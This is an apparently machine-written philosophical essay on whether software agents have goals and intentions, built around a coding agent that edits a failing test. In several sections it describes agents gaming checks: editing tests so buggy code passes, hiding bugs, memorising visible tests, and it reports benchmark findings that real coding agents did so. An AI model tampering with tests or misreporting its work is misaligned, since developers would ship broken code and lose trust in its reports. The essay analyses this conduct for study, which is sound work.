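# Attributing Goals and Intentions to Software Agents: The Selected Action and the Expected Result

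## Actions, expected results, goals and intentions

Attributing a goal or an intention to a software agent means explaining what the program does by what it is trying to bring about. People often do this casually, as when they say that a chess program wants control of the centre or that a navigation app is trying to avoid the motorway. This raises an old problem from the philosophy of action. An agent selects an action and expects a result from it, and either could be described as what the agent intends. Philosophers, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have distinguished the two in different ways.

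Whether a program has goals and intentions matters first for prediction. An observer who knows only that a program edited a file can expect more edits in similar circumstances, while one who knows what the edit was for can also expect the program to look for another route when the file is locked. The question also matters for responsibility, since moral evaluation deals mainly with intentional actions, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes, although a drunk driver who injures someone by accident is also to blame. Finally, a program with goals of its own, rather than goals its makers have for it, would be a candidate for having interests, because things could go well or badly for it.

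### Programs that choose among actions

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and repeatedly chooses actions that change them. Computer scientists have never agreed on the details. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment, without intervention from people or other systems, to meet its design objectives. By that standard, a thermostat is an agent, and so is xbiff, a small utility that watches a user's incoming mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages.

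In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted to define agents in a way that excluded ordinary programs. Their definition requires that an agent act over time and that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails both requirements because it runs once and then waits for the next call, and its output does not normally change its next input. A spell checker that runs on request also fails, though one that corrects a document while the user types might pass. A thermostat still passes, which Franklin and Graesser accept. The definition is easy to meet, and meeting it is poor evidence of having intentions.

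Action selection is the process by which an agent settles on one of the actions available to it at a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the temperature is right. This rule links a temperature reading to a switch and includes no prediction that the room will warm up.

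Decision theory offers a way of selecting actions by their results. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that says how good the outcome is for the agent, and then takes an average weighted by probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is an action, *O* is the set of possible outcomes, *P* with the subscript *A* is the probability of each outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U* is the outcome's utility. The sum is the expected utility of *A*, and according to the theory the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, with a utility of 5. Leaving it has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 otherwise, which averages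 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities of the encumbered, wet and carefree walks were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. To predict a choice under uncertainty, one therefore has to know how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. A learning program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. An action that brings little reward at once may lead to situations that bring plenty later, so most methods also estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. Some methods add a model of the environment and plan by predicting what each action would lead to.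 Others use no model and reinforce the actions that led to reward. Textbooks say that the reward defines the goal of the learning problem. That describes how engineers set up the training but leaves open what the finished program aims at, if anything.

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. They easily meet Franklin and Graesser's conditions, because a command can change files that the model later reads.

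### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a developer gives such an agent a project with a failing test suite, which is a collection of short programs that each run part of the code and compare the output with the correct answer. The developer tells the agent to make the suite pass. The agent can repair the code, edit the failing test, or do nothing. It edits the test so that the faulty output counts as correct. It expects that the suite will then pass and that the bug in the code will go unnoticed.

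Real agents change the tests, expected outputs or other material that decides whether code is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists this as test-oracle tampering. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment in which such shortcuts were easy to take, and saw both Codex and Claude Code take them. These shortcuts are usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure.

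In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents break their instructions to pass tests. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, such as by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3, so that no correct program could pass. They also told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, still passed 76% of the tasks in one set from real software projects. In another set, where the altered tests contradicted each other, it passed 54%, but only 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a human. The Claude models in the study got most of their passes by editing the tests.

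These rates count actions. Zhong and colleagues define cheating as passing an impossible task, and one can apply that definition without any view about what the agent was trying to do. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer programming projects, describes some agents that wrote features that worked singly but failed together, and others that memorised the visible tests in a lookup table. It calls only the lookup tables "deliberate exploits". The word "deliberate" ascribes an intention, which is inferred from the structure of the code. The inference is plausible, since it is hard to see what else such a table could be for.

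Suppose the agent gives a repair a 50% chance of making the suite pass and an edit a 100% chance. If a passing suite is worth 10 points and nothing else counts, repairing scores 5, editing 10 and doing nothing 0. If an unnoticed bug subtracts 3 points, editing scores 7 and still wins. If the bug adds 3 points, as it might for a saboteur, editing scores 13. The agent makes the same edit in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the action alone whether it is indifferent to the hidden bug, accepts it as a drawback or counts it as a benefit. For the saboteur, the bug is an intended result, which is an expected result for the sake of which the agent chose the action, whether as an end or as a means. In the other two cases, the bug is a foreseen side effect, which the agent expected but which was not part of its reason for acting.

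### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for much later work on the subject, begins by separating three ways people speak of intention. They speak of intending to do something later, of doing something intentionally, and of the intention with which someone acts. The coding agent can illustrate all three. Before it opens the test file, it may write in its plan that it will change the expected value, which looks like an intention for the future. It may then edit the test intentionally, rather than overwrite it by accident while tidying up a folder. And it may edit the test with the further intention of making the suite pass.

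One can have some of these without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book, and so has an intention but apparently hasn't acted. A person who drums on a table for no particular reason does so intentionally, but with no further intention. Anscombe nevertheless thought it implausible that the word "intention" is ambiguous. She warned that a theory based on only one use will probably include claims that are false of the others.

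Anscombe connects them through a special sense of the question "Why?". An action is intentional if the question applies to it as a request for the agent's reason. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, notes that an observer can see that somebody is writing, but only the writer can answer why, for example that a colleague needs informing. Melamed treats such answers as the ultimate test of whether the observer was right about the intention. This is a problem for software, because a language-model agent will print a fluent answer when asked why it edited the test, and that answer may have no connection with how the edit came about. Anscombe had already asked whether people can determine their own intentions just by saying what they are.

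Since then, most philosophers have taken an intention to be a mental state that explains the action. Some followers of Anscombe hold instead that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it. A walker who has taken a wrong turn is a problem for this view, because she intends to go home by the shortest route, but it is odd to say that she is under way on it. The dispute affects where to look for intentions in a machine. If intentions are inner states, researchers need to find something inside the program that plays that role. If intending is a way of being in the middle of an action, how the program's steps fit together over time matters more.

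### Goals, desires and predictions

From here on, a goal is a result towards which an agent's behaviour is organised. Accounts differ on whether the agent must represent that result. On accounts that don't require this, a thermostat has the goal of a warm room. But intention requires being settled on doing something, and nobody would say a thermostat is settled on warming the room. A goal may also belong to someone other than the program. Wooldridge identifies the goal of an ordinary procedure with what its author intends it to achieve. The developer in the coding example presumably has the goal of working software, but this is no evidence that the agent has it too.

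A person can want to do something without intending to do it, because intending requires having decided. For example, a man who has been insulted may want to retaliate and know from his past behavior that he probably will. If he is still deciding whether to do so, he does not yet intend to retaliate.

Prediction is harder to separate from intention because the same sentence can express either. "I am going to fail this exam" is a prediction from an anxious student and an intention from one who plans to hand in a blank sheet. Anscombe tells them apart by how they are justified, since a prediction is supported by evidence that something will happen and an intention by reasons for doing it. Her best-known illustration is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he puts in his basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if list and basket don't match,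 the detective corrects his record, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket. The shopper's list works like an intention because he is supposed to make the world fit it, whereas a prediction is supposed to fit the world.

Many philosophers think that whoever intends to do something also believes that they will do it. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "I intend to come, but I might not". Donald Davidson disagreed, and described a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. The man may be making all ten intentionally while knowing only that he is trying. Even philosophers who reject this example need some condition for intention beyond the belief, since people believe many things about their own future, such as that they will trip on a step, without intending them.

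In philosophy, "intentionality" means aboutness, the feature by which a thought or a sentence is about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of thinking about a piano, where something in the thought picks out a piano. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a mind aimed at objects like a drawn bow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* cautions against confusing it with intention. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes, fears and regrets. If the coding agent has an internal state that is about the test file, that state has content, but it does not follow that the agent intends anything.

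### What one edit leaves open

With these terms in hand, the edit to the test file raises several questions that are easy to run together.

- What did the agent do? It changed a number in a file, edited a test, made a suite pass and hid a bug. These may be four descriptions of a single action, which can be intentional under one description and not under another.
- What did it expect? The example stipulates the two expected results. With a real program somebody has to find out, because a policy that earned reward for similar edits in training might produce this one without predicting anything.
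- What was it after? A passing suite could be the agent's final goal, or an instrumental goal that it pursued only because passing suites bring approval. The unnoticed bug could be a goal or a side effect. Several authors have proposed formal definitions of intent to decide such cases.
- Would it persist? Michael Bratman's planning theory makes commitment, the tendency of an intention to resist reconsideration, central to what an intention is. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them, but some still passed by writing code that recognised the particular test. That is suggestive, though it compares separate runs. It does not follow one agent past an obstacle.
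- How could anyone tell? An investigator can vary the situation and watch what the agent selects, read the text that it writes along the way, or examine the model's internal states. The agent's own explanation might mention only the passing suite, while its behaviour in other projects points to the hidden bug.

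## Whether an intention is directed at an action or a result

When the coding agent edits the failing test, we can say that it intends an action, editing the test, or a result, the suite passing. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the content of an intention, meaning what is intended. If the agent intends to edit the test, it has done what it intended as soon as the file changes, but if it intends the suite to pass, it still has work to do when the edited test fails for some other reason.

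### One action under several descriptions

In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. The water is poisoned, and he is pumping it to kill the people who live there. Anscombe concludes that he performs one action, rather than one for each true description of what he is doing, and that the descriptions fall into an order. He moves his arm in order to pump, pumps in order to fill the tank, and fills the tank in order to poison the inhabitants. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention of the whole series. We can therefore count four intentions, one for each description under which the action is intentional, or only one, the purpose of the whole series.

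Other true descriptions are not part of the order. The man is also contracting muscles that he may never have heard of, and the pump may be squeaking out a rhythm. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives a simpler case, in which someone knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but it is not intentional under the second description because he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus strikes a man intentionally and, with the same blow, strikes his father unintentionally.

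If we keep asking the man at the pump why, he may answer that he wants the inhabitants dead so that better people can take power. That answer describes a future he hopes for and no longer describes what he is doing at the pump. Anscombe sets one condition on such answers, which is that he cannot be doing P in order that Q if he accepts that Q won't happen if he does P. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she sees no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question why. While the water is still in the pipe, it matters little whether we say that the man is poisoning the household or that he is going to.

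The descriptions of the coding agent's edit have a similar order. The agent emits tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model produces one at a time), issues a command, changes a file and makes the test suite pass. "Hiding the bug" belongs in the series only if the agent makes the suite pass in order to hide the bug.

Even if a program acts only by emitting tokens, any intention it has need not be an intention to emit them. Anscombe argues that a person's intention is not directed at whatever sets their body moving, since someone who lifts a cup can say what they are doing without any idea of what started their arm. Similarly, "Why that token?" rarely has an answer except that the token was part of the command.

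### Reasons that cause actions

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* keeps Anscombe's idea that one action can have many descriptions, and adds a theory of what makes an action intentional. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason, and holds that primary reasons cause actions. For example, a person who flips a switch may want to do something that will light the room, and believe that flipping this switch will do so.

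On Davidson's early account, the agent favours an action because of its result. The coding agent would need a favourable attitude towards actions that make the suite pass, and a belief that changing the expected value is one of them. Together, this attitude and belief are the primary reason for the edit. Davidson did not at first treat the intention as anything further, so stating the intention with which the agent edited the test would just redescribe the edit in terms of that reason.

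The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that the reason for an action must be a cause of it because people often have several reasons for what they do but act on only one of them. The coding agent might have an attitude in favour of passing suites, and another in favour of correcting outdated tests, along with a mistaken belief that this test is outdated. Either reason would make sense of the edit. If only the second caused it, the agent made an honest error, but the edit itself would not show this.

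Davidson himself found a problem with the theory. In a 1973 essay he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused him to loosen it, but he did not do so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder version, in which someone plans to signal to an accomplice by shaking, and the plan makes them so nervous that they shake. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. For an action to be intentional, the reason has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

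Software can produce these cases too. Suppose the coding agent decides to disable the failing test and first saves its plan in a notes file. The test runner hits an error reading the notes and skips the failing test. The suite now passes because the agent planned to make it pass, but the agent did not make it pass intentionally.

Many philosophers reply that an intention has to guide what it causes. Someone who lets go of a rope on purpose can stop halfway, whereas the climber's fingers open regardless of what he now wants. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and an investigator can check for such guidance. In the case of the notes file, nothing in the agent tracked whether the runner skipped the test. But the reply doesn't define guidance, and some philosophers, including Anscombe, think the problem shows that the causal approach is hopeless.

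Davidson also held that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. On this view, the poisoner's action is over when he stops pumping. We can call it a killing only once somebody has died, but we are then describing the same movements. By the same reasoning, the coding agent's action ends with the last token of the command. The file system, the test runner and the software that executes the command do the rest.

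Davidson later accepted that people can have an intention before they act on it, and he identified the intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. The object of the intention is again an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Bratman's objection that one can decide between two options while knowing that neither is better. A program that finds two equally good repairs and picks one at random would be in this position. If we weaken the judgement to "no worse than the others", the program would count as intending both repairs.

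### Searle's two kinds of intention

John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), tries to read the content of an intention off its conditions of satisfaction, which are the things that must happen for it to succeed. He distinguishes a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is present while they act. The second kind is needed because people do plenty of things intentionally without planning them, such as jumping up to pace about a room. For the simple case of raising an arm, the conditions are roughly as follows:

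- The prior intention succeeds if I raise my arm, and this very intention causes me to raise it.
- The intention in action succeeds if my arm goes up, and this very intention in action causes it to go up.

For Searle, a prior intention is about an action, such as raising one's arm, while an intention in action is about an event, such as the arm's going up. The action consists of the intention in action and the event it causes. With more complicated intentions, what has to happen can extend well beyond the body to include firing a gun or killing someone.

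The causal clause is meant to deal with luck. Searle uses a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a man who intends to kill his uncle. The plan agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention was among the causes of the uncle's death, but he has not carried it out. On Searle's account, the climber also performs no action of letting go, because his hands open without any intention in action.

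Not everyone agrees that an intention must cause its own success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because they forget about it. It counts this intention as fulfilled, although the person did not skip breakfast intentionally. Searle would have to say that the intention failed, which sounds odd because the person did what they meant to do.

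Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, argues that Searle confuses several kinds of success. A belief succeeds when it is true, so its content and conditions of success coincide, but an intention's content and conditions of success differ. The goal, which Ferrero writes as *g*, distinguishes one intention from another. Whether it was correct to form the intention is a separate question, as is whether *g* came about through the intention working properly, which Ferrero calls executive success. Executive success is a condition on all intentions, so it need not be part of the content of each. If it were, only creatures capable of thinking about their own intentions could have any, which seems too demanding for small children. That requirement would also exclude any program that doesn't represent its own intentions, however well it pursued a result.

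Suppose a human colleague fixes the bug while the coding agent is at work, and the test suite passes. If the agent wanted a passing suite, that desire is now satisfied. On both Searle's account and Ferrero's, its intention has not succeeded, because the agent didn't bring about the result. For Searle, the agent was aiming at a passing suite caused by its own intention, while for Ferrero it was aiming just at a passing suite. On Ferrero's account, we should therefore expect the agent to notice the change and stop. If it made its own edit anyway, we would have some reason to think that the edit was part of its aim.

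### Intending to do something and intending that something be so

These differences stem from a dispute about the grammar of intention. We normally say that someone intends *to* do something, but we can also say that someone intends *that* something be the case. Propositionalists think the second form is basic and that an intention, like a belief, is an attitude to a proposition. They read "I intend to go home" as short for something like "I intend that I get home by going there". Their opponents say that the content of an intention is something one can do, a "do-able", such as going home or editing a test.

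One argument that we intend only things to do is that we can desire more than we can intend. I can want it to rain tomorrow, but I can't intend it. If the content of an intention is always something to do, that explains the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out an argument from translation. "I intend that p" is easy to translate as "I intend to bring it about that p", but it is hard to translate "I intend to go home" into a sentence beginning "I intend that". "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that I don't care whether I arrive. "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I don't care whether I do anything to get there. "I intend that I go home" sounds like a plan to make a habit of it.

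Most philosophers have taken propositionalism for granted without arguing for it in any detail. Lucy Campbell, who defends do-ables, argues from a metaphysical constraint on any account of intention that do-ables should be the default and that the burden of proof is on propositionalists. She examines the arguments in the literature and finds none good enough.

Propositionalists can point to intentions that are hard to match to any single action, such as intending not to be hit by a car on the way home, or intending to have wine or dessert but not both. These cases are most difficult for those followers of Anscombe who think that intending is already being on the way to acting. To a lesser extent, they are also a problem for the simpler view that the content of every intention is an action.

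Ferrero gives a more systematic argument, starting from a simpler attitude called aiming. An agent aims at *g* if it represents *g*, directs its behaviour towards it, and adjusts when something interferes. It can also take advantage of favourable circumstances, including what other agents do. These abilities don't limit *g* to the agent's own actions. In the limiting case, an agent brings about *g* by watching a process that is going well and being ready to step in. For example, a program that monitors a long build, and would restart it if it crashed, can achieve a finished build without intervening. Intentions are more stable than aims and often come with plans, but Ferrero sees no reason why either feature should restrict what an agent can intend.

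Plans do add something to the content, which Ferrero calls a recipe. This gives three forms, where *φ* stands for some action:

- I intend that: *g*
- I intend that: (by way of my *φ*-ing) *g*
- I intend that: *g*-by-way-of-my-*φ*-ing

In Ferrero's example, I may intend to be at a party and not care how I get there, even if someone carries me in while I am asleep. I may plan to drive but be willing to take a bus if the car won't start. Or I may want to show off my new car, so taking a bus would not achieve my goal. People would normally say "I intend to drive to the party" in the last two cases, so the infinitive can hide whether driving is a means or the goal.

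Robert Audi takes a position between the two camps. In *The Scope of Intention* (2017), he describes three types of intention: intending to do something, such as send a letter; intending that something happen, such as that one's students learn punctuation; and intending an object, such as a bottle of wine for one's hostess, which leaves open who will hand it over. Audi thinks that every intention is connected with action, but that the second and third types do not reduce to intentions to do particular things. A teacher who intends that students learn punctuation is ready to form intentions to explain, correct and test, but need not yet have a definite set of them.

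Audi also considers how much an intention can contain. It can include the manner of an action, as when someone intends to correct a child's mistake gently. It can also cover a "script", such as a piano piece that the player knows by heart but could not describe note by note. But Audi doubts that it can include the agent's reason. "I intend to help him because I promised" usually means that I have the intention because I promised. Helping someone because I promised is the same kind of action as helping them, with an explanation added. Similarly, "the agent intends to edit the test in order to make the suite pass" reports what the agent intends to do and then what motivates it. If he is right, an agent prompted to fix the code *out of concern for users* could not simply decide to act from that motive.

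### When another program does the job

Delegation is a good test of these views because the action and the result belong to different agents. Suppose the coding agent starts a second agent and instructs it to get the test suite passing. The first agent contributes only a line of text, and the second does all the repairs.

A defender of do-ables can say that the first agent intends to get the suite fixed, and that getting something fixed is something one can do. Anscombe gives this answer some support with her example of a man who directs a building project that he never sees. It is natural to say that he is building a house, and his knowledge of what is happening comes from the orders he has given. She recognises that this is puzzling, because the builders may not carry out the orders, and then he does not know what is happening. The first coding agent is in the same position if it reports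 that the suite is fixed on the grounds that it told the second agent to fix it.

According to Ferrero, delegation shows that one can intend another agent's action. When I intend that you do something, I rely on you to form an intention and carry it out. Your action is a separate target, whereas my own later actions are normally stages of what I am already doing. A weaker restriction on intention, which Bratman has discussed, would require only that one believe that one can control the result or that one's intention settles whether it comes about. An agent relying on another could meet this requirement if the other agent was reliable, but would otherwise only be hoping for the result.

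Those who hold that intentions are directed at actions can always rephrase an intention that the second agent fix the suite as an intention to bring it about that the second agent fixes it. But "bring it about" describes the pursuit of any result, so it doesn't specify what the first agent will do, and the informative part of the sentence is still the result. Propositionalists, who hold that intentions are directed at results, can therefore describe delegation slightly more easily. This hardly refutes the other view, since some ordinary verbs, such as "hire" and "build", already cover the work of other people.

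Ferrero's distinction between means and goals is more useful for an observer. If the second agent crashes, a coding agent whose only goal is to fix the suite should do the work itself or hand it to another program. If the developer had asked it to try out the second agent, having that agent do the work would be part of the goal, and the coding agent should restart it. In both cases, the coding agent would have started by giving the second agent the same instruction.

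A person can also delegate to themselves, though this is a stranger case. Ferrero imagines someone who intends to exercise tomorrow but expects to be too lazy, so they set up a device that will push them into it. They are treating their future self like another person. A language-model agent may do something similar when it writes instructions for a later session that will have no memory of the current one. There may be one continuous pursuit if the later session adopts the aim from the instructions as its own, but the later session looks more like a second agent if it obeys them only as it would obey any user.

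### Intentions at different levels of detail

Many later theories follow Searle in dividing intentions into two kinds. Alfred Mele calls them distal and proximal, because one is formed well before the action and the other close to it. On most of these theories, the distal intention ends deliberation, leads to further intentions about means, and keeps the agent's plans coordinated. The proximal intention starts the action and sustains it until it is complete.

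Elisabeth Pacherie adds a third level, drawing on research into how the brain controls movement. A distal intention represents the whole action, including its overall goal and the steps towards it. A proximal intention fits the current step to the situation, for example by specifying which cup to pick up and from which side. A motor intention then sets details such as arm speed and grip width. At each level the agent compares the expected result with the actual one, and it can correct small errors at the lower levels without involving the higher ones.

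Experiments suggest that the levels can hold different information. Pisella and colleagues (2000) had people reach for a target that sometimes moved as they began. They were told to stop if it moved, but for about 200 milliseconds their hands followed it anyway. In another version, a green target and a red target sometimes swapped colours. People told to stop when this happened did not make the same automatic corrections. The system that makes these fast corrections apparently tracks a target's location but not its colour. If motor intentions count as intentions, a person can therefore have one directed at a place while intending to reach for the green object.

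In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, Brozzo (2021) denies that planning and acting need separate kinds of intention. Suppose I intend to raise my arm in ten minutes. If I keep track of the time, I will eventually think of this as raising my arm *now*, and the same intention can start the movement. John McDowell has argued along similar lines, and in *What is the content of an intention in action?* he treats intentional action as the exercise of a practical conceptual capacity. We don't usually think that a desire to keep a three o'clock appointment has to be replaced by a different kind of desire at three o'clock.

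An earlier intention and a later, more detailed one can both guide planning and sustain action. Brozzo considers someone who decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday. The decision must persist after they enter the water, because without it they would have no reason to keep swimming and would climb into the boat with their friends. So the earlier intention also sustains the action. The swimmer's new intention to use breaststroke can also lead to further planning, such as how to move their arms.

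An agent also doesn't need a detailed plan to start acting. In an example of Mele's, Wilma sees a baby about to fall from a window and starts running before she has worked out how to save him. In Brozzo's version, she sets off to buy groceries without having chosen a route or even a shop. Coding agents often start this way, listing the files in a project before finding which one contains the fault.

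Brozzo instead proposes a hierarchy of intentions of a single kind. The intention to do *a* is above the intention to do *b* if one can do *a* by doing *b*. For example, having a drink is above drinking champagne, which is above taking a glass from a passing tray. This is close to Anscombe's order of descriptions, but Brozzo treats each level as a separate mental state because people can be committed to an end without being committed to the means. If two people plan to go to a concert by horse-drawn carriage and the horse is ill, the one who intends to go to the concert will take a taxi, while the one who intends to go by carriage or not at all will stay at home.

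The argument works well against a division based on time, but less well against Pacherie's motor level, which differs from the others in the information it uses and how quickly it responds. Brozzo leaves open whether an intention with any content at all could start an action. For language-model agents, her account of planning and acting seems more natural, since the same model writes both the plan and the command, often in a single output. It is harder to say whether anything in such an agent corresponds to motor intentions. The text editor may correct a small mismatch in a line's position without the model detecting it, but the editor is a separate program.

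### Where the coding agent's action ends

An observer can often say what an agent's behaviour is directed at without deciding whether the agent intends anything. In *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, Brozzo defines an outcome as a possible or actual state of affairs that results from a series of movements. The movements of a mechanical arm can be directed at a teacup's being picked up even if no mental state represents that outcome. We could likewise say that the coding agent's commands were directed at a passing test suite. If we do ascribe an intention, the accounts differ on where the action ends and the result begins.

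| Account | What an intention is about | Where the agent's action ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | An action, under an ordered series of descriptions | No sharp line; making the suite pass can still be a description of the edit |
| Davidson | An action of a kind the agent favours | With the last token of the command |
| Searle | An action if formed beforehand; an event if present during the action | With the last event that the intention is supposed to cause |
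| Campbell | Something to do | With the completed deed: the changed file for "edit the test", the passing suite for "make it pass" |
| Ferrero | A state of affairs, sometimes with a recipe | Editing and rerunning are stages of one pursuit, which ends when the suite passes |
| Audi | Acts, activities or states of affairs | Depends on which of these the agent intends |
| Pacherie | The whole plan, the present step or the details of movement | Differs by level; the changed file completes a step but not the plan |
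| Brozzo | States of affairs at several levels of detail | Differs by intention; the changed file fulfils one and is a means to another |

The differences are easier to see when the result is delayed. Suppose the agent edits the test in the evening and shuts down, and a server runs the suite overnight. For Davidson, the agent's act of making the suite pass took place in the evening, although nobody could truly describe it that way until the morning. On Ferrero's account, the intention succeeds when the suite passes, but it is less clear that anyone was still pursuing this goal at midnight. If the server would have restarted the agent after a failed run so that it could try again, then the agent, or the larger system of agent and server, arguably still was. If nothing would have happened after a failure, the pursuit ended when the agent shut down.

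## Which expected results are intended and which are only foreseen

When the coding agent edits the failing test, it expects the suite to pass and the bug to go unnoticed. It may also expect the file's modification date to change and the server to use a little electricity. Nobody would say it intends all of these results. Philosophers and lawyers both separate what an agent intends from what it only foresees, but on different grounds, so a person can be convicted of murder for causing a death that most philosophers would call a side effect.

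### Double effect and the two bombers

The distinction has a long history in moral theology. According to the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version has four conditions. The action must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the harm. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones would fail the last condition, even if the doctor wanted only to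 relieve the pain.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* explains that Michael Bratman made the example famous, drawing on similar cases in Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. A terror bomber attacks a school to kill the children and frighten the enemy into surrender. A strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory next to a school, knowing that the explosion will kill the children. Both pilots expect the same number of deaths and are equally certain of them.

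The pilots differ in the part the deaths play in their plans, even if they want the same things. The terror bomber may be horrified by the deaths and wish there were another way to end the war, but he still intends them, just as a surgeon may regret amputating a leg but still intends to amputate it. If the children survived, the terror bomber's plan would fail, while the strategic bomber's would succeed and he would be relieved.

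### Bratman's three tests

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman turned this difference into three tests of how an intention affects the agent's later reasoning and behaviour.

An agent that intends a means has to work out how to achieve it. The terror bomber must work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be in school and which bombs will get through the roof. The strategic bomber has to solve similar problems about the factory, but he does not have to work out how to make sure the children die.

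Intending a means also rules out intentions that conflict with it. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would help the war effort but alarm the local people, who would evacuate the school before the raid. The terror bomber has to reject the troop movement or change his plan, because he cannot consistently intend both to kill the children and to do something he knows would save them. The strategic bomber can order the troop movement and still bomb the factory.

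Finally, the agent keeps track of an intended means and adjusts its actions to achieve it. If the children move to another school while the bombers are in the air, the terror bomber will change course to follow them when he learns of it, while the strategic bomber will carry on to the factory.

The strategic bomber may still think a great deal about the deaths. He may prepare for reprisals, or choose a smaller bomb to spare some of the children. Agents can plan around results they only foresee, so taking a result into account doesn't show that an agent intended it. We can use Bratman's tests to check whether the agent worked towards the result. The tests also concern what the agent would do in other circumstances, so if both raids go to plan, an observer may see no difference between the pilots.

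Bratman's tests identify what an agent *intends*, which he distinguishes from what it does *intentionally*. A runner may know that a marathon will ruin shoes they would rather preserve. On Bratman's view, the runner may ruin the shoes intentionally without intending to.

### Can one intend to blow someone up without intending their death?

In a 1967 paper on abortion, Philippa Foot described a party of cave explorers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the only exit while the water rises behind him. The others, who have a stick of dynamite, might say that they intend only to blow him out of the way and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this absurd. But his death does nothing to clear the exit, and the others would be delighted if he somehow survived the explosion.

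Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who only needs the enemy to believe the children are dead until the war ends. If the bomber learned that the children had survived but everyone thought they were dead, he would have no reason to go back. By Bratman's tracking test, he intends only that they seem dead. If an agent can describe its means narrowly enough, very few harms will count as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

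Foot's answer was that some results are too close to the means to count as separate from it. Being blown to pieces and being dead are close, but other cases are harder to judge. Traditional defenders of double effect allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but not to perform an abortion to save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics ask why the death of the fetus is not a side effect in both operations, while others ask why it is not a means in both.

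Warren Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and whether that involvement harms them, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. The cave explorers involve the fat man in this way because they need to move his body, and the terror bomber involves the children because the plan needs them to be under the bombs. The strategic bomber's plan doesn't require the children at all. Quinn's test gives the expected answers in these cases, but it also covers some actions that people admire, such as a soldier using his own body to shield his friends from a grenade. Quinn can accept this because he holds only that such harms need a stronger justification.

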